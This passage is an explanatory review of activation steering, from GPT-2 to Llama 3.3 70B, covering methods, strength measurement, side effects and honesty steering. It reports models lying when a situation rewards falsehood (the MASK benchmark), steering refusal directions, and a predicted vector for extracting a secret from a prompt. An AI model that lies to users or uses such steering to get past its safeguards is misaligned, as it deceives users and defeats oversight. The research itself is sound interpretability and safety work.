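# Activation steering from GPT-2 to frontier language models: how effects, side effects and steerability changed with scale

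## How activation steering works

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, and prompting changes only the input text. The usual steering method adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer of the model.

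Researchers demonstrated the technique in 2022 and 2023 on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (weights). They soon applied it to open chat models such as Meta's Llama 2, and by 2024 the AI company Anthropic was steering Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. It is hard to predict how this growth in size should affect steering. A larger model might represent concepts more distinctly and respond more cleanly, but it might also have more layers in which the effect of the intervention can fade.

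### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how the model processes them. A tokenizer turns each token into an ID number ("cat" might become 1777), and a lookup table turns the ID into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

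Each layer computes an update from the token's current vector and adds it to that vector, so the vector is always the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers.

That design makes steering possible. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a vector that an experimenter adds arrives in the same form as a layer's output. Anything added stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream also has a lot of room, with 1,600 numbers per token in GPT-2-XL, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B.

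### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most common method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). CAA starts with contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in one property.

Suppose the target behavior is impatience about rewards, and a multiple-choice question offers $10 now or $100 in a week. The experimenter makes two copies of the question, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with that of the patient answer, and runs both through the model. The experimenter records the residual stream for each copy at one chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter, then subtracts the patient recording from the impatient one. Because both copies contain the same question, the subtraction removes most of what the two recordings have in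 common.

A single subtraction still carries accidents, the plainest being the difference between the letters "A" and "B" themselves. The remedy is to average over hundreds of questions. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, also randomized which letter stood for the behavior, so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. Written out, the steering vector v is the mean difference

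v = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where N is the number of pairs, aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the copy of pair i that shows the behavior, and aᵢ⁻ is the activation for the copy that shows its opposite. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the two means. An experimenter can therefore get by without matched pairs and compare two heaps of text, harmful requests and harmless ones for example.

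To steer, the experimenter lets the model generate as usual and changes the residual stream at the chosen layer:

x′ = x + c × v

Here x is the activation the model computed, x′ is the one it continues with, and c is the coefficient. A positive c pushes the model toward the behavior and a negative c pushes it away. CAA applies the same change at every token position after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector.

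The effect of steering depends on the layer, and researchers usually search for the best one. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which has 32 layers, Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbors, and in the 13-billion version usually at layer 14 or 15. Activations for the two kinds of answer began to separate about a third of the way through the layers. A vector from an earlier layer captures little of that difference, and a change made near the last layer leaves few layers to act on it.

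Activation steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and the distance along that direction corresponds to how strongly the concept is present.

If a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, adding a multiple of that direction strengthens the concept. Other concepts stay unchanged only in the ideal case that *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes, where concepts that do not interfere with each other lie at right angles. Real models probably pack more concepts into the residual stream than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a vector computed from a finite set of examples can also capture whatever else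 happened to vary with the target concept. Braun distinguishes a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all or nearly all concepts are linear, from a weak version, in which some are. Steering requires only that the target concept be linear, so the evidence against the strong version matters mainly for side effects.

### Where the vector comes from

CAA is one of four sources of steering vectors that recur in the literature, and they differ in what they ask of the experimenter.

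The simplest way to make a steering vector uses one pair of prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, called this activation addition (ActAdd). They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, multiplied the difference by a coefficient (typically below 15) and added the result to the activations near the start of another prompt. A pair takes seconds to write, so it is easy to try many ideas, but the vector is noisy because accidental differences between the two prompts aren't averaged out.

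CAA removes much of that noise by averaging over many pairs, and several similar methods vary this approach. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two that appear often in work on honesty. Inference-time intervention modifies individual attention heads instead of the residual stream, choosing those from which a simple classifier can best tell true answers from false ones. Representation engineering collects the differences between contrasting prompts but uses their principal component, the direction along which they vary most, instead of their mean.

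A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides many steering vectors at once, without contrast pairs. It is a separate network trained to reconstruct the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature, and many features match something a person can name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. They steered by clamping, which means holding a feature at a fixed value regardless of the input, often at five or ten times its normal maximum. In effect, this adds the feature's direction with a coefficient equal to the difference between the target value and the current one. Experimenters using contrast pairs choose a concept before looking for its vector, whereas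 an SAE produces millions of vectors that experimenters must then interpret. This difference affects any count of how many concepts a model can be steered on.

The last way to get a steering vector is to train one. The experimenter adds a random vector to the model, whose weights stay fixed, measures how far the output falls from the desired one, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the model itself. Subramani and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in 2022, a year before ActAdd. Any objective that a formula can score will work, and *From Directions to Cones* (2025) cites later work that optimized a vector for a behavior such as refusal while limiting its effects on unrelated outputs. The drawback, as Turner and colleagues noted, is that every new vector needs its own optimization run.

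### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Having found a direction, an experimenter can also remove it. Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1. The product u · x measures how much of the activation x lies along u, and the operation

x′ = x − (u · x) × u

subtracts exactly that much. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, set the two operations side by side under the names activation addition and directional ablation. A toy case with two dimensions shows the difference. Take an activation of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0). Adding the direction with coefficient 2 gives (5, 4). Projecting it out gives (0, 4). Addition moves every token by the same amount, while projection removes whatever is there, which may be a great deal for one token and nothing for the next. Projection therefore has no coefficient to choose. Experimenters usually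 apply it at every layer, because later layers can otherwise write the missing component back in.

The two operations test different things about a model, and an experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ran both on the same behavior. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes answered requests that involved a conflict of values and sometimes asked a clarifying question instead. The experimenters averaged the activations at layer 40 of 80 for the requests that drew a question, subtracted the average for the others, and scaled the result to length 1. They built the vector from half of the 100 requests and tested it on the other half. Adding the vector was enough to produce the behavior. The model asked a question on 40% of the test items without steering, 0% at coefficient −12 and 86% at +12, and the rate rose with the coefficient across the five settings in between.

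Projecting the direction out tests whether the behavior depends on it. Doing so reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves swapped roles. Projecting out a random direction changed the wording of most answers but barely changed the counts (19 and 23). Most of the behavior therefore depends on the direction, but some of it remains without it.

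### How strong is a push

A coefficient by itself says very little about how hard an experimenter has pushed. The effect depends on the length of the vector it multiplies (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and on the length of the residual stream that receives it. The useful measure is relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer:

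relative strength = |c| × (length of v) / (typical length of x)

A steering vector of length 10 with a coefficient of 3 adds a vector of length 30 to the residual stream. In a model whose residual stream has a typical length of 100 at that layer, the relative strength is 0.3. In a model where the typical length is 400, the same vector and coefficient give a relative strength of only 0.075. An experimenter who used a coefficient of 3 in both models and saw a weaker response in the second might conclude that the second model was harder to steer. Matching the relative strength used in the first model would have required a coefficient of 12.

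Such gaps are common. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured raw mean-difference vectors in Alibaba's Qwen3 family of open models. At a coefficient of 1, their relative strength ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across model sizes, without consistently rising or falling as size increased. With raw coefficients and a fixed layer, steering appeared to have a larger effect in larger models. Correcting the units alone removed this trend, as did correcting either of two other measurement choices alone.

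The same problem arises within a single model. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream gets longer with depth, and *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason the same coefficient has different effects at different layers. Papers differ on how to compare layers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the absolute length of the added vector to compare layers of one model and relative strength to compare models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, argues that raw coefficients also fail for comparisons across layers. That seems the safer view, because the residual stream can lengthen so much with depth.

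Published coefficients are even harder to compare because papers scale the vector itself differently. *From Behavior to Mechanism* gives every vector a length of 1, while *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately keeps the length that the subtraction produced. Raj rescales all vectors at a layer to their average length, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the size of the added vector as a fraction of the length of each token's activation. A coefficient of 12 may give a strong push under one of these conventions and far exceed what the model can tolerate under another.

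Relative strength puts steering in different models on a common scale, but equal relative strengths may not have equal effects. In the Llama experiment above, the text stayed fluent at a relative strength of about 1 (coefficient 12 against a median stream length of 12.1). *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) rules out that setting for a Qwen vision-language model, where the expected result was degenerate text. The residual stream there had a length of roughly 244 to 391 and the steering vectors 33 to 59, so a relative strength of 1 would have required a push about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. The difference could come from the models or from the behaviors being steered, so a fair comparison between models has to try a range of strengths in each one.

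### What experiments measure

Effect size is how much steering changes the target behavior, relative to the same model without steering. On the short-sighted reward questions, Panickssery and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the impatient answer an average probability of 0.49 without steering, 0.66 with coefficient +1 and 0.44 with coefficient −1. The effect size is 0.17 in one direction and 0.05 in the other, so reporting one number per behavior can be misleading. Researchers also use different units. Some report probabilities, while others report the share of responses that show the behavior or a 1-to-10 rating from another language model. Braun measures the change in the gap between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

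A side effect is any change that steering makes other than the intended one. Researchers usually check for side effects by giving the model a knowledge test such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with and without the steering vector. Other checks measure the fluency of the text or behaviors that the steering wasn't meant to change. Side effects outside these tests go unmeasured, and Raj found settings that passed the chosen benchmarks but hurt performance on others.

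Steerability is how reliably a given concept or behavior responds to steering in a given model. A vector with a good average effect may still move some prompts in the wrong direction, so Braun reports the share of prompts that do this alongside the average. To rank behaviors, Braun and Tan and colleagues both steer at a series of coefficients (seven, from −1.5 to 1.5, in Braun's case), fit a straight line to the average responses, and use its slope. A steep slope means that changing the coefficient has a large and orderly effect. The slope also depends on the coefficient's units, so slopes from different models, like raw coefficients, are not directly comparable.

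### What "scale" mixes together

Scale in the narrow sense means parameter count, which is only one possible reason a new large model might respond to steering differently from an old small one. The models in the steering literature also differ in how they were trained and how they answer. GPT-2 learned only to continue web text. Llama 2 Chat trained on two trillion tokens, and Meta then tuned it on example dialogues and on human preferences for helpful and safe answers. Today's frontier models have had even heavier post-training, and many write out long reasoning before they answer. Each of these differences could change how a model responds to a steering vector. Post-training might sharpen a direction that barely existed before, such as refusal, while long reasoning gives the vector more tokens to act on and the model more chances to return to its task.

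Comparing models of different sizes within one family only partly isolates the effect of size. Wu and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs with different data and recipes, so a trend across them can't be attributed to size alone. Raj instead held size roughly constant, testing four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, have the same number of layers and the same width but differ in tokenization and post-training, so any gap between their results has causes other than size.

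Steering methods changed along with the models. Experimenters steered GPT-2 with single prompt pairs or trained vectors, Llama 2 with averages over hundreds of pairs, and Claude 3 Sonnet with SAE features. The largest models are also the hardest to compare. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which only the developer has for most frontier models. Templeton and colleagues did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, and they gave steering strength as a multiple of a feature's maximum, which outsiders cannot convert into relative strength without knowing the lengths of the vectors involved. Comparing GPT-2 with Claude can therefore show that steering works in both, but very little about why it works differently. The best available evidence on scale itself comes from comparing several sizes in one model family, using the same method at matched relative strengths.

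## The first demonstrations on GPT-2 and other small models

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that would make GPT-2 generate a chosen sentence word for word. They used the smallest version of the model, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. They trained a separate vector for each target sentence to make that sentence as probable as possible. Then they gave the model only a start marker and the vector, and let it generate text until it stopped.

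The experimenters scored the results with BLEU, which measures how much two texts overlap in short word sequences and reaches 100 when the texts are identical. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 scored 100 when applied at every token, and more than 99 when applied at the first token only. The same procedure scored 34 at the embedding, before the first layer, and 7 just before the output.

Perfect recovery alone doesn't show that the vector relies on what GPT-2 has learned about English, because the vector is large enough to store the sentence outright. Subramani and colleagues estimate that a 128-word text takes up about 900 bytes, while the vector takes up 1,536. They therefore repeated the test on random strings of tokens and on real sentences with the tokens shuffled. Recovery was best for real sentences, worse for shuffled ones and worst for random strings, so the vectors rely partly on GPT-2's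 knowledge of English.

A vector trained for one sentence is useless for steering anything else, but differences between such vectors could be used to change a sentence's sentiment. The experimenters averaged the vectors for 100 positive sentences from Yelp reviews and those for 100 negative ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They added multiples of this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland." Multiples of 0.5 and 1 changed nothing, but at 1.5 the model wrote "the desserts were very tasty." Steering from positive to negative worked less well. At 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitions of "bitter" and "taste", and only at 2 did the model write "the taste is unpleasant." On the full test set, the method did about as well as several systems built for changing sentiment, though the best of those systems clearly beat it.

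### The wedding vector, step by step

Turner and colleagues replaced this training with ActAdd, which needs only one pair of prompts. They worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, the largest version of the model, which has 48 layers. Their running example makes the model talk about weddings:

1. The experimenter runs the model on the word "weddings" and saves the residual stream just before a chosen layer, here layer 16. There are two saved vectors, one for the start marker that opens every prompt and one for the word.
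2. The experimenter does the same with a single space in place of the word.
3. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves zero at the start marker, which is the same in both runs. At the next position it leaves 1,600 numbers, the steering vector.
4. The experimenter runs the model on a new prompt, such as "I'm excited because I'm going to a", and pauses before layer 16. There the steering vector, multiplied by the coefficient (here 1), goes into the residual stream of the prompt's first token.
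5. The remaining layers run as usual. Later tokens draw on the altered position through attention, and in this way the change reaches the prediction at the end of the prompt.

After step 5, "wedding" is the most probable next word. The fragment "br", which can begin "bridal", also becomes more probable, while "game" and "movie" become less so. Across 500 web documents, the vector made "bride" about five times as probable on average and "wedding" nearly three times. The probability of "Image" fell the most, by about 30%, though the word has no evident connection with weddings.

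ActAdd changes only the first few positions of the prompt, whereas CAA changes every position after it. That probably explains why GPT-2-XL could tolerate some very large coefficients. The vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" is roughly as long as the residual stream vectors it is added to, and the experimenters used it with a coefficient of 10. They estimated that about 90% of the content at the altered positions then came from the vector, yet the model still wrote readable (and abusive) text, because later tokens could use the rest of the prompt, which was unchanged. When the experimenters altered the last position of the prompt, the syntax broke. A relative strength of 10 is therefore a much milder intervention in ActAdd than in a method that changes every token.

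Tests with random vectors helped show that the direction of the steering vector mattered. A random vector as long as the anger vector at coefficient 1 had no visible effect on the text, and one ten times as long changed the content but left it about as coherent as before. Another check showed that steering does more than add an extra word to the prompt. The experimenters took the raw embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. The completions were hardly any angrier, so most of the effect depended on what the first 20 layers had computed from the words.

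### Effect and damage on GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues added the wedding vector at each layer in turn and had the model continue "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times per layer. Without steering, about 2% of completions contained any of nine wedding-related words, such as "bride" and "honeymoon". With the vector added at layer 6, the best layer, more than 90% did. The effect was much smaller for other topics. For each of several subjects, the team made a vector from a single word, doubled it, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether 100 completions of "Did you know that" were on topic. The on-topic share rose by 5 to 20 percentage points for every subject except art, where steering failed. The wedding prompt also favored a large effect, because the experimenters had picked it to give the model an opening to mention weddings.

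They looked for damage in two ways. One used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The ratio of the steered model's perplexity to the unsteered model's is below 1 where steering improves prediction and above 1 where it worsens it. The team sampled 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and half of them contained a wedding word. With the vector at layer 16 and a coefficient of 1, the ratio fell as wedding words became more frequent and stayed near 1 on unrelated text. In a smaller comparison, it was 0.875 for sentences about weddings and 0.994 for others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 and 1.132, so the extra word helped about as much on wedding sentences but noticeably worsened prediction on the others. A bare word is a poor prompt,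 so this result is little evidence of how steering compares with a proper instruction.

The other check used 29,774 sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts. The model had to supply the missing word in items such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the answer is "water". The experimenters recorded how often the right word was among the model's top k guesses, for various values of k. The wedding vector made almost no difference to these results, but the experimenters did not test its effect on reasoning.

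These results are weaker evidence that steering is harmless than they seem. Steering worked best at layer 6, but the perplexity test that found little harm used layer 16. Adding the vector anywhere before layer 9 made the model worse at predicting sentences about shipping. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 also did damage, and several of the featured examples used coefficients of 4, 10 or 15. The team acknowledged that some of its demonstrations had probably harmed the model's capabilities.

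Running time was the only measurement aimed directly at larger models. The experimenters timed models of several sizes on batches of random tokens, with and without ActAdd, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The share of running time added by ActAdd fell as the models grew. ActAdd also needs no gradients, so any machine that can run a model can steer it. This is what the team meant by saying that the method scales naturally with model size. The timing results don't show whether the vectors work as well in a larger model.

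### What failed

Some failures came from the choice of words. "Love" minus a space, at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, left completions of the prompt "I hate you because" as hostile as before, although "Love" minus "Hate" had turned them into declarations of love. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect, even though the two vectors were similar in size. Small changes to a successful pair about the Eiffel Tower also stopped it from working.

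The usable strength of a vector was just as hard to predict. The team could not explain why a vector meant to make the model talk constantly about weddings produced broken sentences at a coefficient of 100, while the anger vector left the text fluent at 2,000.

Other failures seem to reflect limits of the method or the model. The experimenters tried to make the model follow the word "goose" with a special scream, but got garbled text. Steering could bring some of the rule's content into the output but could not make the model apply the rule under the right condition. They also spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL answer in French, but didn't find one. GPT-2 writes poor French even when the prompt is in French, so a better vector could not have produced fluent answers. A larger model might write better French, but nothing about the goose failure suggests that size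 alone would fix it.

The paper presented a favorable selection of results. For each demonstration, the team generated three completions with and without steering and printed the most compelling pair. They left out one of twelve vectors because its results were unimpressive. The best-known example, in which "I hate you because" continues with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever", was chosen from 30 attempts. The examples show that steering can produce such effects, but the word counts are a better guide to how often it does.

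### Replications on larger models

Turner and colleagues repeated the wedding experiments on GPT-J-6B, an open model with four times as many parameters as GPT-2-XL. The vector again raised the probability of wedding words in particular, and its effects varied similarly with layer and coefficient. They also tried five of the original prompt pairs on LLaMA-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, and only two worked.

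| Contrast pair | Layer, coefficient | GPT-2-XL | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love / Hate | 6, 5 | Hostile prompt continues with affection | Same |
| Intent to praise / Intent to hurt | 6, 15 | Threat turns into a compliment | Same |
| Anger / Calm | 20, 10 | Insults | No anger |
| Eiffel Tower in Rome / in France | 24, 10 | Visitors go to the Vatican | Visitors go to Paris |
| Never talk / talk about people getting hurt | 15, 4 | Text avoids describing the injury | A rock hits the child |

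The table is weak evidence that the larger model was harder to steer, because the steering may have been much weaker on LLaMA-13B. The experimenters reused the layers and coefficients they had found for GPT-2-XL and did not report relative strengths for LLaMA-13B. Their informal impressions of difficulty did not consistently follow model size either. They found GPT-J-6B harder to work with than GPT-2-XL, but Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA, about as easy as GPT-2-XL or slightly easier.

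A later version of the paper added standard benchmarks and tested the "Love" minus "Hate" vector on two newer models of similar size, Meta's OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. In one test, the models continued 1,000 prompts from a collection that tends to draw out toxic text, and an automatic service rated the toxicity. In the other, they continued film reviews, and a classifier checked whether the continuation had the opposite sentiment to the review. The last column gives disfluency, measured as the text's perplexity under a GPT-3 model.

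| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 → 13.8 |
| | Llama 3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| Negative to positive | OPT | 0.445 | 0.564 | 9.4 → 21.0 |
| | Llama 3 | 0.417 | 0.669 | 6.1 → 15.2 |
| Positive to negative | OPT | 0.175 | 0.432 | 9.0 → 24.2 |
| | Llama 3 | 0.138 | 0.268 | 5.8 → 8.6 |

Steering shifted the targeted attribute in all six cases but made the text less fluent each time. Neither model was more steerable overall, since Llama 3 moved further toward positive reviews and OPT moved further toward negative ones. The reduction in toxicity was small, and switching from OPT to an unsteered Llama 3 achieved nearly as much.

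The later version also described ActAdd as the state of the art for turning negative sentiment positive, but that holds only if results from different models are compared. ActAdd succeeded 67% of the time on Llama 3, while a rival method called PREADD succeeded 62% of the time on OPT. On OPT, ActAdd succeeded 56% of the time. PREADD's text was far less fluent, but part of that gap may have arisen because only ActAdd's text was generated from a narrower selection of the most probable words, with a penalty on repetition.

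### What the authors expected of larger models

Turner had earlier found a vector that made a maze-solving network head toward the top-right corner of its mazes. He conjectured that equally simple methods could change a language model deeply, for instance by computing a "niceness vector" from nice and unkind completions and adding it whenever the model runs. Turner and colleagues suggested something similar with a vector for helpfulness. They speculated that ActAdd changes which of a model's goals and priorities are active at a given moment.

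They also expected steering to bring out abilities in frontier models that prompts do not. Their example was a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Prompts might never get it to write eloquent mathematics, because its training text never combined the two, but steering might activate both abilities at once. They doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill.

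The team said it was unsure how much of this would come true, and that steering might never offer more than minor changes of style. The lead author made one testable prediction, giving 65% odds that a competent team could, in no more than eight months, use an "I can't keep secrets" vector to make a model reveal a secret its prompt had told it to keep. The same researcher later tested steering on Google's Gemini models.

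The GPT-2 experiments could support only the more modest claims in that range. They show that a vector made in seconds can change the topic and tone of a text, and that a model can keep writing sensibly after someone alters its activations partway through. They also suggest that GPT-2 represents some topics and emotions roughly as directions.

These demonstrations could not show control over honesty, because GPT-2 has no role as an assistant in which it answers truthfully or lies. A vector made from the words "Bush did 9/11 because" led it to write that Barack Obama was born in "a secret CIA prison". The output resembles text from a conspiracy website, but there was no honest answer for the vector to suppress. The Eiffel Tower example has a similar weakness. Other completions with the same vector sent visitors to Florence and to the French Quarter of New Orleans, so the vector seems to have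 made the model more likely to mention related places rather than changed its belief about one building.

Experiments on GPT-2 could show even less about how steering affects a model's goals. Steering visibly changed the maze network's destination, but GPT-2 had no task to pursue or abandon. A loving continuation of "I hate you because" doesn't indicate how a steered model would treat a user who asked it for help. Testing that required models trained to follow instructions and refuse some of them, such as the Llama 2 Chat models on which Panickssery and colleagues developed CAA.

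## Honesty, sycophancy and refusal in open chat models

Steering in open chat models has mainly targeted honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. These are harder to measure than the topics and tones steered in GPT-2 because they can't be judged from the answer alone. Honesty depends on whether the answer matches what the model represents internally as true, sycophancy on whether it shifts toward what the user believes, and the appropriateness of a refusal on the request. A steered model can therefore give better answers for the wrong reason. If it stops repeating a common myth, its answers may now match what it represents as true, or it may just have become more cautious about everything.

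### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. They found that a simple classifier could use the model's activations to tell true answers from false ones, with accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. They hoped steering would bring more of this information into the output, and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception.

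The method works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

1. The experimenters run each question through the model together with each of its true and false answers, 5,918 combinations in all, and record the output of every head at the last token.
2. For each head, they train a linear classifier to separate true answers from false ones. Many heads do no better than chance, while the best reaches 83% on answers it was not trained on.
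3. They keep the 48 best heads. For each, they compute the direction that leads from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.
4. While the model writes, they shift the output of each chosen head along its direction at every new token. The size of the shift is 15 times the standard deviation of the activations along that direction.

Because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, the procedure amounts to adding one fixed vector per layer. Shifting the heads in random directions had almost no effect on the results, and shifting every head worked less well than shifting only the selected ones.

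The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Without the second factor, a model could get a perfect score by answering "I have no comment" every time. The multiple-choice version checks whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. In the results below, the experimenters found the directions on half the questions and tested them on the other half. All figures are percentages.

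| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups fine-tuned to follow instructions, so all three models have the same number of parameters. Alpaca started at about the same score as LLaMA-7B but gained nearly three times as much from steering. Evidently, training alone can greatly change the effect of steering.

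It is doubtful that the method made these models report their beliefs. The labels came from the benchmark's answer key, so the classifiers could use any difference between its true and false answers, including a more guarded style. In a run that used only 5% of the questions to find the directions, the share of truthful written answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1%, but multiple-choice accuracy barely rose, from 25.7% to 25.9%. If steering had made the model rely on what it had learned, it should also have ranked the true answers higher. Stronger steering also made the models answer "I have no comment" more often. For Vicuna, the two scores in the table imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

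Li and colleagues, however, applied the TruthfulQA directions to three other tests without further tuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains suggest that the directions capture something about correctness in general, though much less than the TruthfulQA scores alone would imply.

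Later work has mostly changed how strongly the method steers. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that steering with uniform strength can spoil answers that were already correct, and it uses classifiers to decide when to intervene and how strongly. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to adapt the steering to the model's activations. This raised the combined score of Llama 3 8B by about 17%, while more than 96% of its answers stayed informative, so the improvement didn't come from declining to answer. However, the test still compares answers with the facts rather than with the model's beliefs.

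### Honesty in representation engineering

*Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids false statements, whereas an honest model says what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. To find a direction for honesty, the experimenters gave a model true statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and compared the activations. The resulting direction told the two conditions apart in more than 90% of new examples.

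Adding or subtracting this direction changed what the model asserted. One model correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but with the direction subtracted, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. When a prompt told the model to lie, adding the direction restored the true answer. GPT-2's earlier completions about conspiracies had not tested whether steering could change the truth of a model's answers. The Everest example tests only one easy fact, however, and a direction built from instructions to lie may partly represent playing the role of a liar.

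On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, adding a fixed honesty vector raised the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat from 31.0% to 34.1% in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the 13-billion version. Using a vector computed separately for each question raised accuracy to 47.9% and 54.0%. The experimenters ran each question once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", then added the difference between the activations. This takes more than three times as much computation as an ordinary run. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting the vector to the question, whereas most steering experiments use a fixed vector.

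*Representation Engineering* interprets these gains as honesty, arguing that the models already knew the right answers. A truthfulness direction, used only to read the activations, picked the right answer 55% to 59% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 66% to 70% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The models' own answers were right only about 30% of the time at both sizes. On this view, larger models know more of the truth internally but don't use that knowledge when they answer. This assumes that whatever an outside classifier can extract is something the model believes. But a network can carry information that doesn't affect its answers, and TruthfulQA provides no independent measure of what the model believes.

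### Comparing statements with beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for lying by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. The researchers ask the model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and count its answer as a belief only if it is consistent. Separately, they put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release for an organization with something to hide. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, even if it is true. The benchmark has 1,500 human-written cases.

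Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A steering method that made a large model more honest would therefore do something that scale alone has not. Ren and colleagues found that representation engineering improved honesty to some extent.

Newer experiments show larger gains on the same benchmark. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three steering methods on Llama 3.3 70B and raised its honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest where the model lied about well-known facts or facts in its prompt, and smaller in less familiar situations, such as prompts that encourage it to invent statistics. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) spread the steering over many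 layers and improved honesty in six of seven open models.

These results, which include a 70-billion-parameter model, are better evidence of steering toward honesty than any TruthfulQA result. However, the standard MASK score does not count an evasive answer as a lie, so steering can raise the score by making a model either more candid or more evasive.

A single honesty vector may also have limits that better averaging can't remove. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.3 70B represents several kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences and events in fiction. They found some directions that separated true from false in every domain and others that worked in only one. Steering along the domain-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, but steering along the general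 direction made performance slightly worse. The model seems to encode truth in general without relying much on that encoding when it answers.

### Sycophancy and six other behaviors

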